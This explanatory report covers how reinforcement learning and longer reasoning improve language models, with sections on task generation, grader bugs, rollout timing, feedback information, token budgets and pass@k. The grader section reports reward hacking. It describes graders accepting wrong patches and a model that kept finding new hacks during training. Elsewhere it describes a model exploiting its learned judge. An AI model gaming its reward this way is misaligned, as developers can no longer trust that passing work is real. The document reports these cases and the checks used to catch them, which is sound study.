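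Reflection AI used three sources of tasks, each with a drawback. Open-source tasks helped early on but needed heavy filtering once the model was strong. Vendor tasks were hard and well made but expensive. The company therefore relied on its own generators to produce tasks in large numbers, and these needed many rounds of repair.

One task generator starts with a working software repository. An AI agent finds a substantial feature, deletes it and its tests, and writes a specification for rebuilding it. Hidden tests must fail while the feature is missing and pass once the original code is restored. Other agents then search the files for remaining copies of the deleted code, because a model in training could find them too. Another generator designs graduate courses in 38 areas of mathematics, lists the concepts in each, and asks a model to write problems that combine several of them.

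Generators like these partly ease the shortage of tasks, but they use more compute because models write, attempt and audit each candidate task. This compute isn't counted in the size of the RL run. Epoch AI expected such overheads to matter, and noted that experiments to find out which problems and rewards work could cost far more than the main run. Generated tasks also need reliable answers, which are harder to guarantee as the tasks approach the limit of what the generating model can solve.

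### Graders that accept wrong answers

Automatic graders have bugs, like other software. The data company Snowflake audited its software tasks and found that the graders for nearly a third of them accepted an incorrect code change.

Such a gap does more damage in training than in a test. If a model solves a task properly in 10% of its attempts and writes a wrong patch that passes in another 10%, half of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. If the wrong patch is easier to write, the model may learn to produce it more often than the correct one.

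Graders can also be too strict. The answer to a physics question can depend on whether the model takes gravity as 9.8 or 9.81 m/s², and the judge models used for Beam only sometimes accepted 3.51 m/s when the reference answer was 3.5. The company rewrote such questions to state the precision, units and constants. These errors mostly add noise, whereas a reliable loophole steadily trains the model to exploit it.

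Reflection AI describes several checks. For command-line tasks, the reference solution had to pass all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to fail all five. An adversarial agent with a list of known tricks then tried to earn full marks without doing the work, and the company discarded every task on which the agent succeeded. During training, a judge model also read the solutions that passed their tests, and any it flagged as a hack earned no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length.

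Even so, the model kept finding new hacks, and the company had to update the judge's instructions during the run. This problem is specific to large runs, where 100 million attempts give the model many chances to find gaps in the graders. A grader that works well enough for a short experiment may be inadequate for a run a hundred times larger.

### Waiting for long rollouts

Training on long tasks takes time as well as compute. About 2% of Beam's rollouts lasted more than an hour. If durations are independent, a batch of 100 rollouts has an 87% chance of including at least one that long. A program that waits for the whole batch would therefore usually spend most of an hour waiting for a few slow rollouts. In about a fifth of training steps, at least one of the rollouts used had taken more than six hours.

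Reflection AI avoided the wait by continuing to train while rollouts were unfinished. Its system ran up to 110,000 rollouts at once and, like ScaleRL, updated the model in the middle of them. As a result, the tokens used for an update came from a model that was five versions old on average. The system also discarded rollouts that exceeded a deadline set for each task, so a solution that takes longer than its deadline can never earn a reward.

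Running attempts side by side doesn't remove the delay between trying something and learning from it. If one attempt takes a week, a four-week training run has time for about four rounds of trying and learning. More chips would add attempts to each round without adding rounds.

Tasks with tools also need ordinary computers. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can execute code. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments, and that its fleet peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs. That is about 84 for every chip in the main RL run. SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap* lists sandbox startup time among the major delays in a rollout. Sandboxes also fail in odd ways, for instance when a model creates a million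 files and uses up the memory.

### Work that no program can check

Even within maths and science, Beam's training left out requests for proofs and written explanations, because these need a more sophisticated judge. Where possible, the company converted them into questions that are easy to grade. For example, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk became a question about what the moment of inertia is, which has a short formula as its answer. After the conversion, the reward no longer depends on whether the derivation is sound.

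To train the model for conversation, Reflection AI used a learned judge that compared each reply with a fixed alternative. With the first version of the training recipe, the model's scores peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited the judge. With the second, the scores levelled off early, and with the final version they kept improving. The judge's predicted win rate for Beam against the rival model GLM-5.2 was 56.5%, close to the 56.3% measured with human raters.

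Learned judges can therefore work outside maths and code. But the company still needed fresh human ratings every two weeks, because the judge's ratings could drift away from people's as the model changed. Each round covered replies to 200–300 prompts, with five people rating each pair of replies. This human work is much harder to increase tenfold than chip time.

### One bit per rollout

Even with perfect tasks and graders, a pass-or-fail reward carries very little information. Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this makes RL far less efficient than pre-training, and that the gap grows as tasks get longer.

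Information is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss is one bit. If a model passes a task with probability p, learning the result gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail rollout provides at most one bit of information on average, however many tokens the model writes. It provides one bit when the model's chance of passing is 50%, 0.47 bits when the chance is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1% or 99%.

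In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most words are partly predictable from the ones before, and Ord estimates that a token carries about 3 bits for most of training. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4's weights could store about 3 bits per token of training text, though this is a measure of capacity, not of how much the model learned.

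The table shows these figures applied to short and long rollouts. The gap per FLOP is a third wider than the gap per token because RL also uses compute to generate each token.

| Tokens per rollout | Most bits per token | Pre-training's advantage per token | Pre-training's advantage per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 times | 4,000 times |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 300,000 times | 400,000 times |

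Ord suggests that models of o1's generation used more than 10,000 tokens per rollout and that training on long software tasks could take over a million per rollout, which would put the gap in the millions.

Beam's 100 million reinforcement learning rollouts could provide at most about 100 million bits of pass-or-fail information, or 12.5 megabytes. Its pre-training provided about 9 terabytes, at 3 bits per token, and used less chip time.

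Yet Beam's DeepSWE score rose by six points over the last fifth of the run, which supplied less than 3 megabytes of information if the rollouts were spread evenly. A count of bits evidently doesn't measure how much a model improves. Ord accepts that the argument gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and that bits differ in value. Much of the information in pre-training concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas a reward always concerns the task the developer cares about.

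The base model's existing knowledge also matters. If the model can already try two approaches to a problem, one bit is enough to specify which is better. This fits the theory that RL mainly changes which strategy a model uses. Teaching it many new facts through pass-or-fail rewards would be far slower.

Ord attributes RL's success to its teaching narrow skills deeply, and he expects gains outside the trained areas to become rarer. Beam provides some evidence against that expectation. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during part of the run that included no search or browsing tasks. But browsing is similar to the multi-step reasoning that Beam was trained on, so the result shows a skill carrying over to a related task, which is less than the breadth that Ord credits to pre-training.

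Developers can also make the feedback denser. One way is to give partial credit, but this adds little information. The five-level judge used for Beam's conversation training could provide at most 2.3 bits per reply, and Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine scale. Going from one bit to a few barely narrows a gap of several hundred thousand.

Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, changes this calculation much more. Beam's developers trained separate experts for agent work and for conversation, then used distillation to merge them into one model. The merged model wrote its own attempts, and at each token the training program compared its probabilities for every possible next token with those of an expert. An attempt of 100,000 tokens provided up to 100,000 corrections, whereas an ordinary reward provides one score for the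 whole attempt. Copying a skill this way takes little compute, but it requires a teacher that already has the skill, and the first model to acquire it must still learn from the sparse reward.

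## How does performance grow when a model reasons for longer?

A developer pays for RL once, but reasoning tokens add a cost on every task. In the simplest case, where one model works on one problem in a single line of thought, its score usually rises with the number of tokens, by less and less per token, until it levels off. Some small open models stop improving at around 10,000 tokens, while some frontier models on long cyber-security tasks were still improving at tens of millions.

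### Why more tokens help

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all its work on the problem within the first few tokens. Writing out intermediate steps lifts this limit, because the model can use each result to work out the next one.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested models on puzzles of adjustable size. Each puzzle lists the on-or-off values of 3 to 16 variables over several trials, with the outcome of each trial. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a known rule, and the model must identify which two. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

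When DeepSeek's conventional model V3 had to answer directly, it failed almost as soon as the puzzles grew. It lost accuracy mainly on one kind of rule when it wrote out its working. The reasoning model R1 stayed nearly perfect throughout, and its responses grew steadily longer as the puzzles gained variables and trials.

The rules that caused trouble were "exactly one of the two is on" and its opposite. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial with a positive outcome. If the rule is "both are on", only 28 of the 120 pairs remain possible, compared with 64 if the rule is "exactly one is on". Each trial rules out fewer pairs, so the model has more left to check, and the models did write more on these puzzles.

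Reasoning for longer also gives a model the chance to fix its mistakes. If each step of a 50-step solution is right 98% of the time, the whole solution is right only 36% of the time. A model that catches and fixes half of its errors raises that to 61%. Checking and backtracking are therefore worth the extra tokens, as long as the model doesn't too often replace a correct step with a wrong one.

These advantages depend on the task. The puzzles have a systematic procedure that always leads to the answer, so a model can get closer to it by using more tokens. If a question depends on a fact that the model never learned, more reasoning may not help.

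### Effort settings and token limits

A developer can train one model to support several effort settings, such as low, medium and high, by naming the level in the prompt during RL and penalizing long answers more heavily at the lower levels. The setting shifts the typical length, but the model still varies the length from problem to problem.

A higher setting doesn't always produce a longer chain of thought. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6's Ultra setting uses about as much effort as the Max setting below it, but speeds up the work with four subagents.

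Researchers use budget forcing to control exactly how long a model reasons. If the model starts to end its reasoning early, their program adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. At the token limit, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer.

*LLM Complexity* (2026) measures how performance changes with reasoning length, using one chain of reasoning per problem. The model generates 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and the chain is then cut at a series of shorter lengths, with the model asked for an answer at each cut. Because the answers to a problem all come from the same chain, differences between lengths don't come from random variation between chains. But a model told in advance that it had only 2,000 tokens might have used a quicker method, so the results may understate what it can do with a small budget.

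### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis costs

On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in inference compute took the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Turning the equation of that line around gives the compute needed for a given score:

compute = compute at 20% × 10^((score − 20) / 30)

Each extra percentage point multiplies the compute required by 10^(1/30), or about 1.08, and these increases compound. If reaching 20% takes one unit of compute, going from 20% to 21% takes another 0.08 units, and going from 79% to 80% takes another 7.4 units.

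Forethought points out that exponential growth in compute is typical of brute force, though some refined methods have it too. Its example of a real improvement is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that can't affect the result. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent, which doubles the slope on a logarithmic axis. If o1's slope doubled, the climb from 20% to 80% would take ten times the compute instead of a hundred. Cutting the price of every token to a third would save money at each score, but the climb would still take a hundred times the compute.

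The rising number of tokens needed per point may also partly reflect the test. Suppose the model solves each problem only if it can use some minimum number of tokens. The score at any budget is then the share of problems whose minimum fits within it. A straight line with a slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens means, for example, that 30% of the problems have minimums between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and another 30% between 10,000 and 100,000. In this simplified picture, later points take more tokens because the remaining problems need far more work, not because the model is wasting tokens. This also explains why slopes differ between tests, since the score would jump suddenly on a test whose problems have similar minimums.

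### Where open models stop improving

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for the point where longer reasoning stops helping two open reasoning models, R1-32B and s1-32B, which have 32 billion parameters each. R1-32B was trained on chains of thought from the larger R1. The researchers used budget forcing on 60 AIME problems, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

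| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

R1-32B gained about 21 points per tenfold increase in tokens between 500 and 8,000. Both models did best at around 12,000 tokens and then declined slightly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

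Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking, in which a model abandons a correct answer. They read 80 cases where the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In another 16, it had tried a second method and made a mistake.

The evidence that accuracy levels off is much stronger than the evidence that it declines. R1-32B's accuracy on AIME drops by 0.9 points after 12,000 tokens, or about half a problem out of 60. The paper's count of changed answers also conflicts with its accuracy figures. The count implies a net loss of 18 correct answers between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but R1-32B's accuracy rose by about one point over that range.

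The best reasoning length depended strongly on the problem's difficulty. On MATH-500, where problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and about 7,500 on the hardest. A single limit for every problem would waste tokens on the easy ones or cut off the hard ones.

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, ran a much larger study, with eight open models and more than 30 billion generated tokens. They let the models choose their own lengths on AIME and GPQA Diamond, then compared short and long chains on problems that had produced both. These are the accuracies for four of the models:

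| Model | Easy, short chain | Easy, long chain | Hard, short chain | Hard, long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

On easy problems, short chains were right more often than long ones for all eight models. On hard problems, the result depended on the model. Qwen3-32B was twice as accurate in its long chains as in its short ones.

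Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the training method causes this difference. Methods like GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, have a known length bias, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 with a method that stays more stable over long chains. This explanation is tentative. R1-32B learned from R1's chains but is in the group that does better with long ones, although only by one percentage point.

Long chains may also have more wrong answers because a model keeps writing when it is stuck, not because the extra tokens cause errors. Researchers can separate these two explanations by cutting one chain at several lengths, which keeps the problem and the early reasoning the same, but not by comparing chains that the model ended by itself.

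Most of these open models are far smaller than frontier models, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so the length at which they stop improving is a poor guide to newer systems. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, plotted benchmark scores against tokens for models from successive half-years. Scores levelled off in every period, but on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the top scores came at ever larger token counts. The points come from different models, so the curves' shapes reflect differences between models as well as the effect of tokens.

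He also compared OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at their low, medium and high effort settings. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use in conversation, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model can already handle the easier tests, while harder ones need a larger model to make good use of the tokens.

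### Frontier models with millions of tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured much longer runs. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit an answer, keep working and submit another. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

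The table compares the budgets that published tests typically use with the larger ones in this study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
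| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose only slightly, but the token budget grew by only a third, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gains varied widely between models.

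These budgets include everything the model reads as well as everything it writes, so they aren't comparable with the 12,000 tokens at which R1-32B peaked. If the model rereads 100,000 tokens of notes and tool output at each step, 100 steps use 10 million tokens even if it writes very little.

The curves also can't go down, because a run counts as solved once any of its answers is correct. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback by their first or last answer alone, and scores fell on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, much like the overthinking in small models. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

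Many runs stopped making progress long before they used up their token budget. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. A larger budget can't help a model that has settled on a wrong answer and has no way to find out that it's wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't.

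Cyber-security tests show the clearest continuing gains. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. It takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no tested model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this test and a shorter one. Performance rose log-linearly with compute, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%, with no observed plateau.

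In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was also still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested a later version of the model, which levelled off within that budget after completing most of the steps. It may have levelled off only because the test left little room for improvement.

Long tasks need large budgets partly because they contain more work. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI recorded the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person takes, though with a lot of variation. The pattern is consistent with the straight lines coming from tests whose problems differ widely in size. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on one of them may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

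### Reasoning past the lengths used in training

The point where a model's performance curve bends may depend on how long its chains of thought were during RL. Suppose a developer capped a model at 100,000 tokens per training task. On a new task, the model might stop improving at 100,000 tokens, even if allowed a million, or it might keep improving well beyond that limit. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) calls the second case compute extrapolation.

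The definition needs a figure for the most compute a model "normally" used on a task in training. Tillman chooses the amount N such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. He leaves out the top 1% so that a rare task that used unusually large amounts of compute doesn't set the limit.

In his example, every task uses 10¹⁷ FLOP except one, which uses 10²¹. In a run of a million tasks, that task takes just under 1% of the compute and N stays at 10¹⁷, but in a run of 100,000 tasks it takes about 9% and N jumps to 10²¹. The definition therefore removes the effect of a single outlier only when the run is large enough.

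Tillman describes the extrapolation itself with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it uses 20 times N, its ceiling is 20. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier curve predicts:

performance at compute C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Here f is a curve fitted to the model's results below N. Suppose f gives 50% at N and predicts 70% at ten times N. If the model scores 60% there instead, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 means the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means extra compute no longer helps. Tillman expects the slope to fall as compute increases further beyond N.

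He thinks o1 and R1 could not extrapolate in this way, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some domains. *Reasoning Cache*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives this some support. It reports that standard RL limits a model's improvement beyond its training budget, because the model then faces situations unlike those it trained on. Its proposed method uses the model's ability to summarize its reasoning, and lets models keep improving at lengths about ten times those in training.

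The results for frontier models also fit Tillman's account. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the AISI study levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. But developers may have trained the newer models on longer tasks, which would raise N without any extrapolation.

Outsiders can't settle this because developers don't publish how much compute their training tasks used. If a curve bends at 10 million tokens, N might be 10 million and the model might not extrapolate at all, or N might be 100,000 and the ceiling might be 100. The definition also requires the same method in training and testing. An evaluator who adds summaries or repeated submissions that the developer didn't use in training is measuring a different system.

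Tillman expects ceilings to be highest where a model can easily recognize partial progress, as in maths and cyber-security. AISI found gains at very large budgets on some tasks in these fields. He also warns that extrapolation makes dangerous capabilities harder to evaluate, since a test that stops at ordinary budgets could miss abilities that appear only with much more compute.

### Keeping track of a long job

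A million tokens of work are useful only if the model can still find and use the important parts. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it can go wrong well before the window is full. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives the example of Vending Bench, where models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes lose track of what they are doing and then lose large sums of money. In long conversations, models can also dwell on earlier mistakes until the user gives up and starts a new chat.

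The software around the model, often called a harness, can help by controlling what stays in the context. In the AISI study, the harness prompted the model to summarize its earlier work whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, then replaced that work with the summary. This lets a run continue past the limit of the context window, but a summary can leave out a detail that matters later.

If performance levels off early as a model uses more tokens, the cause may be the harness rather than the model. McFadyen and colleagues list poor context management, step limits and timeouts among the possible causes of weak gains from extra tokens.

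The choice of token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI found that raising the token limit in its cyber tests noticeably raised these estimates. If one model gets a million tokens and its successor gets ten million, part of the apparent progress comes from the larger budget. But a test that gives both models a million may miss progress that appears only in longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. Any single score should be reported with its token budget and, on long tasks, a description of the harness.

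## Does reinforcement learning make reasoning better, or only longer?

A reasoning model may score higher than its predecessor because it writes more tokens, or because it makes more progress with each token. Comparing the two models at the same number of tokens, or at the same score, separates these effects.

On a log-linear curve, a higher score at equal length can be converted into fewer tokens at equal score. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds b points, a model that leads by v points at equal length can match the other model's score with 10^(v/b) times fewer tokens. With a slope of 20 points, for example, a six-point lead means reaching the same score with about half the tokens.

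Both models also have to work on the same problems. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest level of a set of puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest. Over the same range, the tested models' average responses grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. Length mostly tracked difficulty in these tests. Li and colleagues also warn that a long chain may justify an answer after the fact or copy a teacher's style, so it isn't evidence of good reasoning.

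### One gain, divided two ways

In October 2025, Toby Ord split the gain of one reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the part from better reasoning at equal length and the part from longer reasoning. He assumed that Anthropic had made the model by adding reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted the newer model's scores at several reasoning lengths, drew a straight line through them on a logarithmic axis, and measured how far below the line the older model lay. That gap is the gain at equal length, and the further rise along the line is the gain from longer reasoning.

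| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers. The 28-point gain over that range is 19 points per tenfold increase in length, so the six points at equal length are equivalent to about a doubling of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, length grew by a little more than tenfold, and the nine points are equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in tokens. The improvement in quality looks larger when measured in tokens than as a share of points.

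The straight line is least reliable for AIME, where the scores start close to zero, but Ord still attributed most of the gain to length when he used an S-shaped curve. The choice of models is a guess. If Anthropic also improved the newer model in other ways, the part of the gain due to RL would be smaller. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already a finished chat model, so the comparison doesn't cover everything RL can add to a model that has only been pre-trained.

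Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same pair of models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, and they attributed the improvement about equally to training and longer reasoning. They measured it as compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to scores for a family of models, found the compute corresponding to the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the older model's compute. The result was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

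To isolate the effect of training, they turned off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking and compared the model with the older one. If a tenfold gain is split evenly, training and thinking each contribute a factor of about 3.2.

With extended thinking off, however, the newer model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Epoch AI counts the benefit of those tokens as training, while Ord counts it as length. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, doubling the tokens adds 5.7 points and tripling them adds 9. Counting those points as training instead of length raises training's share of the gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%. On this test, then, most of the disagreement comes from how each analysis classifies the newer model's longer answers with extended thinking off. The two analyses also use different units, and a point on a test doesn't correspond to a fixed multiple of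 compute.

### Whether length deserves the credit

A user who turns off the long chains to save money loses 28 of the 34 points, so Ord's 82% is the right figure for judging that trade-off.

Length didn't necessarily cause 82% of the improvement. Ord himself says that RL taught the model to use the longer chains productively. Separating the causes would require a fourth measurement, the older model's score when it reasons for 30 times as long as usual, which neither analysis has.

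Suppose the older model would gain x points from longer reasoning without RL. If x is 28, longer reasoning helps just as much without RL as with it, and Ord's split also shows how much of the gain each factor caused. If x is zero, the older model can't use the extra tokens at all, and none of the 34-point gain would exist without RL. Longer reasoning would then add nothing if it came before RL, but 28 points if it came after. Averaging the two orders gives 14 points to length and 20 to RL, which lowers length's share to 41%. x is probably between zero and 28.

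The split also doesn't show what mix of better and longer reasoning ten times more RL would bring in the next generation of models. That mix affects how much inference compute RL can replace. Ord notes that results on ARC-AGI suggest the slope usually stays the same. Outsiders can't check this well, because each new model also includes improvements unrelated to RL.

### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

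A higher score at equal length could mean that the model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, no amount of RL compute will enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the maths benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

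A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so average pass@1 climbs from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the RL-trained model's average can't exceed 50% because it never solves B.

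Ordinary RL does little to keep problem B solvable. A group of 16 rollouts contains no correct answer 72% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model's attempts more alike. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this explanation for the loss of rare solutions and argues for moving the model gradually towards harder problems. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), most of the benefit of a modified training method came from keeping such problems solvable, though the evidence covers one model family and two maths benchmarks. Repeated attempts help most on these problems, so losing them lowers accuracy more when a model gets many tries.

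Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that their RL-trained versions wrote. They concluded that RL helps a model find its existing lines of reasoning more efficiently but adds no new ones. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of solvable problems, because the stronger model supplied reasoning that the weaker one lacked.

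### Replies to the pass@k result

The models in that study may have received too little RL, or the wrong amount on each problem. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, reports that prolonged RL increases coverage, the share of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite that result and agree that large gains usually appear where the base model starts with low coverage.

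More training can also reduce the number of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts (pass@256) as training went on. Some problems that the model had never solved became solvable, but more dropped out, so the total fell. A falling pass@256 doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. Practice on other problems can teach it a method that also works on a problem it had never solved.

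Another objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find a given answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt with both correct reasoning and a correct answer. The paper applied it to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, which Yue's team had also tested. On this score, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

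They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these come to about +1.0 and −0.43. Training thus favours correct reasoning on average, even though some faulty attempts earn a reward. But the argument only works if some attempts already contain correct reasoning. It explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, which Yue and colleagues don't dispute, and says nothing about where a new method would come from.

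The evidence on whether base models reach correct answers by guessing is mixed. Yue and colleagues read the models' correctly answered solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems (school maths). Each model had answered 25 problems correctly, and the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of them, compared with 23 for the RL-trained model. On hard AIME problems, the base model had a valid solution for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for four out of six. They also found that base models caught up on coding tests, where guesses rarely pass. Wen's team covered far more attempts, but relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge them. They checked the judge by hand, but one wrongly accepted solution among 1,024 is enough to count a problem as solved, and a judge that tended to reject untidy working would penalize base models unfairly.

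### When coverage grows and when it shrinks

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both outcomes in one model, Qwen3-14B. This table shows the percentage of problems it solved before and after RL on maths problems.

| Test | Base, one attempt | After RL, one attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | After RL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
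| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The two AIME results conflict, but each rests on only two problems out of 30. On AIME 2024, the base model had solved one of the two lost problems in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in just one, so the difference could easily be chance. The same study included GPQA Diamond, where a high pass@k means little because random guessing among four options would find the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

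Coverage expanded most clearly on BoxNet, and adding coding problems to the training raised it further, to 67%. However, the added problems lowered coverage on CodeContests, where the model lost 22 problems that the base model could solve and gained 12. The base model had solved one of the lost problems in 375 of 1,024 attempts, while every program the RL-trained model wrote for it ran out of time. But the RL-trained model succeeded 74 times on a problem that the base model never solved.

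For each of 240 questions, the team also had a language model sort 16 solutions from each model by strategy. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one coding question, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 solutions after RL used a faster binary search.

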